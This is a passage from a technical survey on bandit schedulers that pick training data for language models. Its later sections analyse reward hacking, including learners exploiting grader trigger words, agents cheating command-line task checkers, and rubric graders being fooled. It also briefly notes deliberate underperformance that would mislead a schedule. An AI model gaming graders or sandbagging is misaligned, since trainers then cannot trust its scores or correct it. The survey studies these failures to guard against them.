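Suppose that trivia always gives a reward of 0.2 per round and addition always gives 0.1. Multiplication gives nothing until the learner has had 50 rounds of addition, and 0.5 per round afterwards. A scheduler that picks trivia for 200 rounds collects a total reward of 40 and has no regret by the usual definition, because trivia was the best arm in every round. Fifty rounds of addition followed by 150 of multiplication would have given a total of 80.

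Arora, Dekel and Tewari introduced policy regret in 2012 to account for this. It compares the scheduler's total payoff with the total that another sequence of choices would have produced, including the effects of those choices on later payoffs. In the example, the policy regret compared with the second sequence is 40. Arora, Dekel and Tewari also proved that if payoffs can depend on the whole history of choices, no bandit algorithm can guarantee that policy regret per round shrinks toward zero. Training meets this condition because each update can affect everything that follows. A guarantee is possible if payoffs depend only on a limited number of recent choices.

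Stronger results are possible if the payoffs change in a known pattern. In a rotting bandit, an arm's payoff falls each time the scheduler picks that arm, as happens with a dataset that the learner is mastering. If the arms don't affect each other, the best strategy is to pick the arm with the highest current payoff.

In a rising bandit, an arm's reward can grow each time the scheduler picks it, so a scheduler that compares current rewards can fail badly. Suppose one arm always yields 0.3 and another yields 0.01 on the first pick, 0.02 on the second, and so on. Picking the first arm for 100 rounds yields 30 in total and picking the second yields 50.5, but the scheduler would abandon the second arm almost at once.

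The payoff from a training task may rise while the learner acquires the basics and fall once it has mastered them, and practice on one task also changes the payoffs of others. McKenzie and colleagues describe this as non-stationarity that the scheduler partly causes. Their method shares evidence between related problems to detect such changes faster, but it doesn't plan for them.

### Floors, warm-up and forgetting

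Every safeguard against stale estimates uses part of the training budget. A sampling floor of 5 percent, split evenly across all arms, diverts at most 5 percent of the draws. In a run of 10,000 rounds with 20 arms, it provides 500 draws, or 25 per arm. A floor of 1 percent for each arm would take 20 percent of the budget with 20 arms and all of it with 100.

A small floor keeps every arm available, but the trainer may be slow to detect changes. With a batch of 256 problems, 20 arms and a total floor of 5 percent, each neglected arm gets a problem about every one and a half steps, so collecting 32 problems from it takes 50 steps. To collect 32 from every arm within 10 steps, the trainer would have to reserve a quarter of the batch. Training on these problems is still useful if the arms are, so how much training is wasted depends on how many arms the learner has mastered or can't yet solve.

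During warm-up, the scheduler samples the arms evenly and collects its first measurements. PAC's warm-up lasts 50 steps, or 102,400 rollouts. This is 10 percent of the puzzle runs and 12.5 percent of the runs on mathematics, code and logic. If sampling evenly already gives a good mixture, little of this training is wasted.

A 50-step warm-up may be longer than PAC needs for its estimates. Its window covers 16 steps, and under even sampling the variance of its beliefs nears its final value in about 10. But early signals can reflect the model learning the answer format, and a longer warm-up lets that phase pass. Yu and colleagues used 50 steps throughout, so their results don't show which length is best.

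SEC has no warm-up. It starts every arm's estimate at 0, so the first batch draws almost evenly from the arms. Starting at 0 would be risky in a scheduler that trains on only one arm per round, because the first arm to receive a positive signal would immediately look better than all the untried ones. Starting every estimate near the maximum instead leads the scheduler to try each arm before it settles on any.

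Faster forgetting makes estimates more current but noisier. For a moving average, the averaging rate determines both:

| Rate | Updates until old evidence counts half | Equivalent number of equally weighted signals | Lag behind a steady change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 3 | 1 update |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 9 | 4 updates |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 19 | 9 updates |

If an arm's true payoff falls by 0.02 per update, an estimate updated at a rate of 0.1 is too high by 0.18, and one updated at a rate of 0.5 is too high by 0.02. The slower rate can still be better for a noisy signal, because its standard error is less than half as large.

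These figures count updates, so for a rarely chosen arm the lag in training steps can be much longer. A trainer can check for this by recording the number of steps since each arm's last measurement. If that number is large for an arm with a low estimate, the scheduler may be avoiding the arm because of what the learner could do much earlier in the run.

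## Training whose benefit comes later or on other tasks

A bandit scheduler can choose badly even when its signal is exact, because it credits each choice only with what the program measures immediately afterwards. If training on a task improves performance fifty steps later, or on a different task, the arm that produced the improvement gets no credit for it.

For example, a learner might have 20 steps to split between two tasks. Task A adds 1 point to the learner's score for each of the first 10 steps spent on it, then nothing. Task B adds nothing for the first 5 steps spent on it, then 3 points for each step after that.

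| Schedule | Points from A | Points from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B throughout | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| A for 10 steps, then B for 10 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| A and B in turn | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| A throughout | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A scheduler that follows immediate gains trains on A for 10 steps, after which neither task produces an immediate gain. If it then happens to train only on B, it ends with 25 points, no more than with even sampling. If it instead chooses between the tasks by coin flip, it averages about 14 points, because it wastes more steps on A before B starts to produce gains.

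A scheduler that compared the tasks over 8 consecutive steps would choose B from the start, because B earns 9 points in that time and A earns 8. Comparing them over 7 steps would still favor A, which earns 7 points to B's 6. More accurate measurement wouldn't help, because B's early zeros are correct.

### Short-horizon bias

Wu, Ren and colleagues studied this problem for the learning rate in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018). Finishing training with every candidate value would take too much computation, so a program that tunes the learning rate automatically compares losses after a few steps. This favors values that lower the loss quickly over values that reach a lower loss by the end of training, a tendency called short-horizon bias.

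Their model is a noisy quadratic, in which the loss along direction i is hᵢθᵢ²/2 plus a constant, and the curvature hᵢ determines how steeply the loss rises. Each training step uses a loss with the correct curvature but a randomly shifted minimum, much as the loss on one batch differs from the loss on the whole dataset. A high learning rate makes good progress along the flat directions but keeps the parameters fluctuating along the steep ones. Cutting the rate reduces these fluctuations and lowers the loss at once, but it nearly stops progress along the flat directions.

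An invented example with two directions shows the effect. The steep direction has a curvature of 1 and a noise variance of 1, and the flat one has a curvature of 0.01 and no noise. Each starts with an average loss of 0.50.

| Learning rate | Loss after 1 step | Loss after 220 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| 1 for 200 steps, then 0.1 for 20 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

After one step the low rate looks better, but it ends with about eight times the loss.

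Wu and colleagues compared schedules on a problem with 1,000 directions and 250 training steps. A schedule tuned for the final loss reached a loss of 4.25, the best fixed settings reached 42.19, and a greedy schedule, which chose the best settings for the next step each time, reached 63.86. Measurement error did not affect the greedy choices, because they came from an exact formula for the expected loss. When the gradients had no noise, the greedy schedule matched the one tuned for the final loss. The greedy learning rate is also optimal, at least for the simplest form of training, when all directions have the same curvature and noise. The bias therefore requires both noise and uneven curvature, which are both present in most neural-network training.

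They then trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tuned the learning rate's starting value and speed of decay for horizons between 100 and 20,000 steps. Tuning for 100 steps gave a decay exponent more than 100 times larger than tuning for 20,000 steps, so the learning rate became far too small. After 20,000 steps, the training loss with the 100-step schedule was over 1,000 times higher, though the gap in test error was smaller. In another experiment, the program adjusted the learning rate during the run by looking 5 steps ahead. The rate soon fell to very small values, both on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Using a single batch for the whole look-ahead instead raised the rate so high that training became unstable.

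Wu and colleagues also warn that a poor tuning method can find decent settings by accident, so improving the method can make the trained model worse. Similarly, a better bandit algorithm can produce a worse model if its reward measures only short-term progress.

### From learning rates to data

The result applies only partly to choosing data. A learning rate that is too low slows all learning, whereas a poor choice of batch wastes only that batch, because the scheduler can choose again in the next round. The bias is harmless if the arms are independent and each arm's reward only falls as the learner trains on it, as in a rotting bandit. It does harm when the benefit of training on an arm comes later, or when that training prepares the learner for other arms.

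*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on problems that differ in lookahead, or how far ahead the model has to reason. When the maximum lookahead rose gradually to 256, the model reached 98 percent accuracy at that lookahead. When the maximum was 256 from the start, accuracy levelled off near 45 percent. At lookaheads up to 128, both approaches converged, and the gradual one was 1.25 to 2.27 times as compute-efficient. Starting with short lookaheads therefore helped most on the longest ones. A scheduler that considers only immediate gains could miss this benefit, but the experiment used a difficulty-based curriculum, so it doesn't show whether a bandit would miss it.

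Das, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, looked for short-horizon bias in data weights. DoGE and PiKE, two of the data-mixing methods described earlier, look one update ahead. The paper uses an example with a single parameter θ to show how this can fail. Domain 1 has a loss of θ²/2, which is also the target loss, and domain 2 has a loss of (θ − 1)²/2, so the best mixture is all domain 1. But when θ starts far below zero, domain 2 has the steeper gradient and moves θ toward zero faster. With a look-ahead of one update, the weight of domain 1 converges to 0. A longer look-ahead can bring it as close to 1 as desired.

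Domain 2 is the faster choice while θ is well below zero, so the one-step signal isn't exactly wrong here. The problem is how the weights accumulate. Under the published update rule, each step shifts weight in proportion to θ's distance from zero, toward domain 2 when θ is negative and back toward domain 1 when it is positive. From θ = −100 with a learning rate of 0.1, θ reaches zero within about 50 updates. It can then rise no higher than 1, so domain 1 needs more than 800 updates to regain even an equal share. A bandit that discards old evidence would recover sooner.

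For a fixed number of updates N, a longer look-ahead leaves fewer chances to change the mixture weights. Das and colleagues derive a best look-ahead that grows as log N with exact gradients and as √(N log N) with noisy ones. Ignoring constants, the second formula gives a look-ahead of about 83 updates for a run of 1,000, enough for 12 changes to the weights. The proofs assume strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum, unlike the losses of neural networks.

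Their experiment was also small. They trained a network on ordinary digits, rotated digits and digits with noisy labels, and tested it on rotated digits. A short look-ahead gave the rotated digits too little weight. A medium look-ahead gave the lowest loss, and a very long one gave a higher loss than the medium one.

Another drawback of longer look-aheads is that, if the program estimates their effect instead of measuring it, the estimates can be inaccurate. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimated how leaving one example out of one update would change the final loss, then checked the estimates by retraining. For a language model with 1 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the estimated and true effects was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate and 0.28 at the highest. The correlations fell to 0.33 and 0.16 when the estimates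 assumed plain gradient descent, although the model was trained with the AdamW optimiser.

The errors build up with every step between the choice and the measurement. When Deng and colleagues used the estimates to select data, a short or moderate look-ahead often did as well as or better than one that ran to the end of training. The best look-ahead was longer at lower learning rates. A scheduler that actually trains for several steps and measures the result avoids these errors, but the extra steps take more compute.

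The timing of a choice can also matter. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) selected batches whose gradients resembled those of a validation batch. Doing this only in the first 2,000 iterations and after iteration 20,000 kept 96 percent of the improvement from doing it throughout training. A bandit that weights every round's payoff equally would miss this difference between stages of training.

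### Crediting the right arm

When practice on one task helps with another, a scheduler can miss the benefit or credit it to the wrong arm. Prediction gain misses it because the program measures the loss only on the chosen batch. The score changes that Matiisen and colleagues used can credit the wrong arm because they compare a task's score with its score on the previous visit, and practice on other tasks in between may have caused the improvement.

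Suppose the learner scores 0.40 on translation and then spends ten rounds on vocabulary, which raises its translation score to 0.55. A round of translation then raises it to 0.56. The scheduler records a gain of 0.16 for translation, although vocabulary produced 0.15 of it. If the vocabulary score was already near its maximum, vocabulary gets almost no credit, and the scheduler chooses it less often. In the supervised version, the program tests every task after each step, but it still credits each change to the task whose score changed.

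These score changes add up to the sum of each task's score on its last visit, because the intermediate scores cancel. That total is sensible, but the scheduler divides it wrongly among the rounds. The total also leaves out any forgetting after a task's last visit.

The scheduler could instead measure every arm's effect on the target task, but a hard target gives almost no information early on. Suppose a problem requires 20 correct steps in a row, and practice on single steps raises the success rate per step from 0.5 to 0.6. Testing 256 single steps before and after the practice would probably detect the improvement. On the full problem, the success rate rises from about one in a million to one in 27,000, so 256 attempts after the practice would contain no success 99 percent of the time. The measured gain would then be zero, even though the learner has become about 38 times more likely to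 succeed. More generally, according to *h1* (2025), the signal-to-noise ratio scales with the success rate when the learner gets a reward only at the end.

Measuring every arm's effect on every task would assign the credit correctly, but 20 arms and 20 tasks make 400 pairs. At one measurement per round, measuring each pair 25 times takes 10,000 rounds, and the learner may have changed a great deal by then.

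### Forgetting cycles in Minecraft

Training on one task can also harm another. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues trained an agent to fetch any of 107 Minecraft items on request within five minutes. Many items require others first, as mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe. The program measured learning progress on each item as the difference between a fast and a slow moving average of the success rate. It gave extra weight to progress at low success rates and devoted about 90 percent of the practice to the 20 percent of items with the most progress.

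The experiment compared a scheduler that rewarded only improvement with one that rewarded change in either direction. An item counted as learned if the agent succeeded at it more than 5 percent of the time.

| Method | Items learned |
|---|---|
| Even sampling | 17 |
| Even sampling, bonus for collecting any item | 43 |
| Even sampling, bonus only for items not yet learned | About 70 |
| Improvement only, with the same bonus | 79 |
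| Change in either direction, with the same bonus | 82 |

The difference between 79 and 82 understates the problem, because with the improvement-only scheduler the number of learned items repeatedly dropped sharply and then recovered. Kanitscheider and colleagues explain the cycle with saplings, which the agent finds on the surface. When success on saplings improved, the scheduler chose them more often, so the agent spent more time on the surface and improved at other surface items too, which led to still more surface practice. Meanwhile the agent forgot how to collect underground items, and the scheduler received no reward for items whose success rates were falling. Only 24 of the 107 items are on the surface, so the total fell. After 1,000 to 2,000 optimisation steps, the scheduler detected progress underground again, and the agent relearned those items quickly.

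The scheduler's moving averages had a time scale of 1,250 steps, and this delay may have lengthened the cycles. The paper presents the work as partial and shows only one run per method, since each took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but it reports that runs varied little. The cycles are clear evidence that a signal based only on improvement can cause this failure, but the three-item difference in the final counts is weak evidence for any conclusion.

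A scheduler rewarded only for improvement can earn reward when the learner forgets a task and relearns it. If the success rate falls from 0.8 to 0.1 and returns to 0.8, the scheduler receives no penalty for the fall and a reward of 0.7 for the recovery. Rewarding change in either direction raises the total to 1.4, but works better in practice because the reward arrives during the fall, so the scheduler returns to the task before the learner has forgotten much. A scheduler that planned ahead to maximise this reward could increase it by causing forgetting.

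The fall also has to show up in the measurements. If 10 percent of requests cover the neglected four fifths of the items and attempts last the full five minutes, each of those items gets roughly one attempt every 80 optimisation steps. Kanitscheider and colleagues found that such occasional practice was enough.

Rewarding both rises and falls wastes more practice when the success rates are noisy. Suppose 18 arms are stable at 0.5, where two measurements of 64 rollouts each differ by about 0.07 on average, and one arm has really fallen by 0.2. If the scheduler samples in proportion to the size of the change, the falling arm gets only about 14 percent of the practice. A stable arm at 0.5 also gets more than three times as much as one at 0.98, because its measurements vary more. The trainer can ignore changes smaller than two standard errors, but in this example that would hide any fall of less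 than about 0.18.

Learning progress also doesn't show whether a task will be useful later. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) adapted the either-direction scheduler to Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They combined 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting a certain number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. A language model judged which tasks were worth learning, and the program multiplied the sampling weight of the others by 0.001. This worked better than learning progress alone. However, the language model judges a task before any benefit appears, so the method can wrongly exclude a dull task that would have helped later.

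### Longer windows, planning and retention tests

| Remedy | What it detects | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer block of training on one arm | Benefits that arrive within the block | Later benefits | Fewer decisions |
| Planning whole schedules | Any effect on the final score | Differences between the trial runs and the real one | Many complete runs |
| Retention test | Forgetting on the tested tasks | Benefits still to come | Extra rollouts |
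| Trial branch | Faster learning of a later task | Effects on tasks not tried | A short training run per arm |

A longer averaging window does not fix short-horizon bias by itself. Averaging many of task B's early zeros still gives zero, so the scheduler has to train on B for several steps in a row. For the trade-off between noise and delay, Kanitscheider and colleagues derive the best gap between two measurements of a success rate:

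**best gap = (8σ² / (n × c²))^(1/4)**

Here σ² is the variance of a single attempt, n is the number of attempts per measurement, and c is the rate at which the slope changes. If the success rate is near 0.5 and the slope changes by 0.0001 at each step, the best gap is about 32 steps with 200 attempts per measurement and about 71 steps with 8.

Planning over whole schedules removes the bias in principle, but even two arms and 20 steps allow over a million schedules. Matiisen and colleagues formulate scheduling as a planning problem but use bandit-style rules instead, because solving the planning problem would take many training runs. Wu and colleagues used 5,000 tuning steps, each requiring its own training run, to fit two numbers for a small network. A trainer could use a small model to search over schedules made of a few long phases, though the best schedule for a large model may differ.

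Retention tests take much less compute. Testing 20 tasks with 200 attempts each takes 4,000 rollouts. In a run that uses 2,048 rollouts per step, testing every 50 steps adds about 4 percent to the total rollouts. The standard error of the change in a task's success rate between two tests is at most 0.05, so a fall of 0.10 would usually be noticeable. The program can then raise the forgotten task's share of training directly, without rewarding the scheduler for random changes.

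To detect later benefits, Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose training the model briefly on the next stage and recording how fast it learns. They report that selecting examples with large gradients beat random selection on the current stage, 62.4 to 58.2, but slowed learning on the next stage and nearly doubled forgetting. These numbers deserve little weight because the paper doesn't specify the exact model or datasets and describes an "intended implementation". The reasoning behind the test is still sound, because two updates can lower the current loss equally but move the parameters in different directions, one much better for the next task than the other.

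A scheduler could use the same test to compare arms. It would save the model, train one copy on each arm for a while, then train every copy briefly on the later task and compare the results. With 10 arms and 100 steps per branch, doing this every 10,000 steps adds 10 percent to the training steps. Each branch should probably end with a short learning-rate decay, because in the noisy quadratic, losses measured at a constant learning rate had little obvious relation to the losses after 50 further steps of decay.

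## When the grader can be fooled

A grader's mistakes affect the scheduler's choice of tasks as well as the learner's updates. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such mistakes and conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate.

A grader's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and learnable if it depends on something the learner controls, such as the answer's format or a particular phrase in it. Random errors mostly slow training down, but learnable errors can make it stall or collapse, even when they are rare at the start.

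### Random errors

Let f be the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. With random errors:

**measured success rate = f + J × true success rate, where J = 1 − f − m**

J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for a coin flip, and negative for a grader that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive that the learner improves when J is positive and gets worse when J is negative. They confirmed this by adding artificial errors to the grading of Python problems. In their theory, a noisy grader with a positive J leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect one but takes longer, and real runs end before reaching it. At J = 0.3, their model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were rejections of right answers and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8 under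 clean grading.

Some models tolerate a lot of random grading error. Gupta and Joshi report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0 percent on MATH500 after training with the scores reversed on 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.9 percent after training with correct scores. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when the scores were reversed on 30 percent of the questions.

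Random grading errors shrink the measured slope of the success rate to J times its true value. If the grader accepts 20 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of right ones, J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a true rise from 0.40 to 0.60 appears as a rise from 0.44 to 0.56. The scheduler then trains the arm less than it should, but the measured slope still has the right sign.

Absolute advantage has a different problem late in training. If the learner gets 99 percent of an arm's problems right and the grader rejects 5 percent of right answers at random, the measured success rate is 0.94 and the signal is 0.47, compared with 0.20 under a perfect grader. The arm never looks finished, because most of the remaining differences in score come from the grader. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the same effect on the learner, where small grader errors can dominate the remaining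 gradient near saturation. The model's developers also traced some plateaus to shortcuts that were easier than genuine reasoning.

### Errors the learner can repeat

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compares types of grader error by planting flaws in graders of arithmetic problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the learner reached only 0.6 percent accuracy when the grader accepted any answer containing a certain trigger word, compared with 85.6 percent under a clean grader. With a different trigger, accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent. The learner did not exploit a third trigger, which worked only half the time. The damage depended on the extra reward for using the trigger, multiplied by how often the learner used it at the start.

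By contrast, when the tests for a set of coding problems were too lenient in ways the learner couldn't exploit, its training score rose by 8.4 points and its accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed.

A scheduler can add to the damage from a learnable error as follows:

1. By chance, a rollout triggers the error and the grader accepts a wrong answer.
2. If the grader rejects the other seven rollouts on that problem, the accepted one gets an advantage of 2.65 under GRPO. The update makes answers like it more probable.
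3. The measured success rate rises. The slope becomes positive, and absolute advantage grows until the grader accepts half the rollouts.
4. The scheduler sends more training to the arm, which reinforces the exploit further.
5. Eventually the grader accepts everything. Both signals fall to zero and the scheduler moves on.

The table follows an arm of hard problems through these stages, with invented numbers.

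| Step | Correct rollouts | Exploiting rollouts | Measured success rate | Rise over the last 100 steps | Absolute advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 400 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 500 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the only other arm has a sound grader and a success rate near 0.80 that rises by 0.02 every 100 steps. Using absolute advantage and a softmax at temperature 0.2, the scheduler gives the exploitable arm 27 percent of the draws at step 100, 73 percent at step 200, 27 percent at step 300 and 2 percent after that. The slope favors the exploitable arm even more strongly at step 200, by 0.40 to 0.02. Using the slope guards against a coin-flip grader but not against this one, because the exploitable arm's success rate really is rising. At step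 200, PAC's formula gives 1.95 for the exploitable arm and 0.84 for the sound one.

By step 400, the arm looks mastered in the records. More training with the same grader would not remove the habit, because every advantage is zero. Repairing the grader at this point may not help either. The success rate would drop from 1.00 to 0, which also makes every advantage zero, and the scheduler would treat the arm as impossible.

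A model that learns to exploit the grader on one arm may also do so on others. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which training on low-stakes exploits led to new kinds of exploit and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour. In its own comparison of closely related models on identical tasks, reinforcement learning was associated with substantially higher rates of exploitation.

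### When correctness falls as the score rises

A learner can come to exploit the grader's errors even without a scheduler. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens, assuming that the grader accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of rollouts that the grader accepts and q the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong. The share of correct rollouts is then p(1 − q). In their model, which has no sampling noise, training always raises p, but the share of correct rollouts falls if 1 − q shrinks by a larger factor than p grows. In the table, p grows by a factor of 1.8 between steps 200 and 300, while 1 − q shrinks by a factor of 4.8, from 0.16 to 0.033.

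Two effects determine whether q grows. One comes from the exploits already among the accepted answers and gets stronger as their share increases. The other depends on what right answers and exploits have in common. An update that favors right answers over rejected ones may favor exploits even more, or it may work against them. In simulations with a simple learner, correctness rose when 10 percent of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell at 30 percent, and fell throughout at 50 percent.

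They also trained a half-billion-parameter language model on a digit-replacement task, using a grader that checked only part of each answer. After 20 rounds, the grader accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test problems, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The conditions favored this exploit, because the model had already practised it in supervised training and every problem came with a hint that made it easy.

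The most important result for schedulers is a proof that, if the grader is the only source of information about correctness, no monitor can use the training record alone to reliably detect wrong answers that the grader accepted. In that case the record, meaning all the problems, rollouts, scores and gradients of a run, looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. Every reinforcement-learning signal described so far is computed from this record, so no choice of signal, averaging window or bandit algorithm can guarantee that a scheduler will tell a sound arm from an exploited one.

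The proof covers the worst case, so some clues may still work in practice. For instance, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had the learner write answers with the grading criteria in view, then measured how probable those answers were without the criteria. This measure closely followed an independent panel's scores in all four runs, and peaked within 100 steps of when those scores did. It needs no second grader, but four runs don't establish that it works for other kinds of exploit.

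### How common exploitable graders are

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,860 tasks from five collections in which an AI agent works at a computer's command line. The researchers told three leading models to pass each task without doing it, and didn't show them the grader's code. A language model then judged whether each passing attempt was genuine. It found 3,632 exploits across 409 tasks, or 22 percent of the total. The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false alarms. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used test of agents, 47 of the 89 tasks had an exploit.

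These figures give the share of tasks that a determined agent can cheat on, not the share on which a learner would discover the exploit during training. Nobody tells the learner to look for exploits, but it makes far more attempts. If one rollout in 1,000 triggers an error by chance, the probability of at least one error is 23 percent in 256 rollouts and 92 percent in 2,560. A scheduler that gives an arm ten times as many rollouts can therefore make discovery much more likely.

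Trainers often grade answers to open-ended questions using a rubric, which lists the criteria for a good answer, and a language model that decides which criteria each answer meets. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models graded the same answers, but its grades did not influence training. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the trained model's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

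| Grader and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger, medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Stronger, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the learner's training scores rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, this learner peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weak grader's scores kept rising until the end or nearly the end, so a scheduler using their slope would have kept rewarding the arm for 250 steps while the learner's medical answers got worse.

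Tests on fixed answers gave little warning of this. On medical questions, the weak grader wrongly credited only 10.3 percent of the criteria before training, but 39 percent of the first new credits were wrong. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that a more accurate grader can be easier to fool. They fine-tuned a small language model to recheck mathematical answers that a rule-based program had rejected. Fine-tuning raised the model's precision on fixed answers from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But the learner learned to fool it, and the best score of that run was 55.6, compared with 57.3 when the same model graded without fine-tuning.

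The risk differs between subjects, which matters when one scheduler covers several. Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a known one mostly err by rejecting right answers. On MATH500, Gupta and Joshi report 10.4 percent wrong rejections and no wrong acceptances for a rule-based grader, compared with 16.2 percent wrong rejections and 33.6 percent wrong acceptances for a language model. In a mixture of mathematics and open-ended writing, the writing arm is therefore more likely to show false progress.

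### Wrong answer keys

Even a grader that works perfectly can reward wrong answers if the answer key is wrong. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish wrong keys that match answers the model sometimes gives from wrong keys that match none of its answers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 mathematics problems, replacing between 10 and 90 percent of the keys with wrong ones. The table gives the model's average scores on six mathematics tests. Its average before training was 24.8.

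| Share of wrong keys | Learner never produces them | Learner can produce them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

When 90 percent of the answer keys were wrong, training on wrong answers that the learner could produce left it worse than before. When the wrong answers were ones it never produced, the 80 problems with correct keys were still enough for a large gain. The gap was wider on three tests of other subjects, where the scores with 50 percent wrong keys were 49.1 for answers the learner could produce and 57.2 for answers it never produced.

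The harmful condition was probably harsher than real data, because the researchers replaced each key during training with a wrong answer that the model had just given. Gupta and Joshi report a milder result for keys taken from a model's own errors. Their average loss was 1.5 points when 10 percent of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were.

A scheduler that chooses single problems would tend to avoid the ones with harmless errors in the answer key and keep the ones with harmful errors. If the learner never gives the key's wrong answer, its success rate is zero, and so are the signals for both difficulty and progress. If it sometimes gives that answer, the problem looks moderately difficult, and the learner then appears to make progress as it adopts the wrong answer.

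Yang and colleagues propose replacing a problem's answer key with the learner's own most common answer if that answer keeps becoming more common and was also the most common in the past. When half the keys were wrong answers within the learner's reach, this raised the average from 35.5 to 41.9. It works because, at first, training on problems with correct keys also improves the answers to problems with wrong keys. But an answer can become more common without being right, and with 90 percent of the keys wrong, the method reached only 25.1.

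### What experiments have tested

No published experiment appears to have given a bandit scheduler a mix of sound and exploitable arms and measured how much training each received. The claim that schedulers amplify exploitation is therefore an inference from two well-supported findings. Research on schedulers shows that they favor arms with rising or intermediate success rates, and research on grader errors shows that exploitation produces such rates. The size of the combined effect is unknown.

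The closest evidence comes from *SimHack* (2026), which varied the order of coding problems in reinforcement learning. Training on easy problems first led to earlier exploitation than many other orders did, and other curricula delayed it substantially. More rollouts per problem could also make exploitation start earlier. Easy-first training may speed up exploitation because it puts the hard problems late and close together, when few right answers compete with the exploits. The arithmetic of GRPO fits this explanation. An exploit that is the only accepted rollout out of eight has an advantage of 2.65, but only 0.77 if the grader also accepts four right answers.

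Bandit schedulers often move from easy to hard problems by themselves, as DUMP did on logic puzzles, so they may share this weakness. But a scheduler that uses absolute advantage gives few rollouts to problems the learner almost never solves, and those are where a newly found exploit gets the largest advantage. Such a scheduler might therefore delay the discovery of an exploit and then speed up its spread.

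The scheduler's speed also matters. If the learner takes 200 steps to learn to fool the grader and the scheduler averages its signal over 1,000, the learner will finish before the arm's share of training grows much, but the scheduler may keep favoring the arm long afterwards.

A curriculum can also make training with an unreliable grader more stable. Early in training, *VI-CuRL* (2026) removed problems on which the learner was uncertain. Its learners improved more smoothly when the reward was agreement with their own majority answer, a setup known to be unstable without such a curriculum. That experiment did not mix sound and exploitable tasks either.

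### Defences

#### A separate grader for the scheduler

The scheduler can take its signal from a second grader that isn't used to update the learner. The learner then gets no direct reward for fooling the second grader, though it may fool it by accident if both graders have the same weakness. If the second grader scores 64 rollouts from each of 20 arms every 50 steps, it grades about 1 percent of the rollouts in a run with 2,048 per step. A sample of 64 rollouts would usually be enough to notice a difference of 0.15 between the success rates reported by the two graders.

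Even with an accurate separate grader, the choice of signal matters. In the example above, such a grader would give success rates of 0.09, 0.08, 0.03, 0 and 0. If the scheduler rewards only improvement, the arm gets no reward. If it rewards change in either direction, which helps against ordinary forgetting, the fall from 0.08 to 0.03 makes it train more on the arm, where the training grader reinforces the exploit. When the training grader's scores rise and the separate grader's fall, the program should stop training on that arm until someone has examined the arm.

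A separate grader can share the faults of the first. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading models used as graders made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent votes. A flawed rubric also misleads any grader that follows it. Even with the stronger grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, judges given no rubric preferred the model as it was before reinforcement learning on 78.4 percent of the questions. The separate grader should therefore use different criteria as well as a different model.

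A bandit scheduler also can't correct for answers that don't reflect the learner's ability. A learner that deliberately underperformed would distort a schedule based on its success rate. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility.

#### Audits

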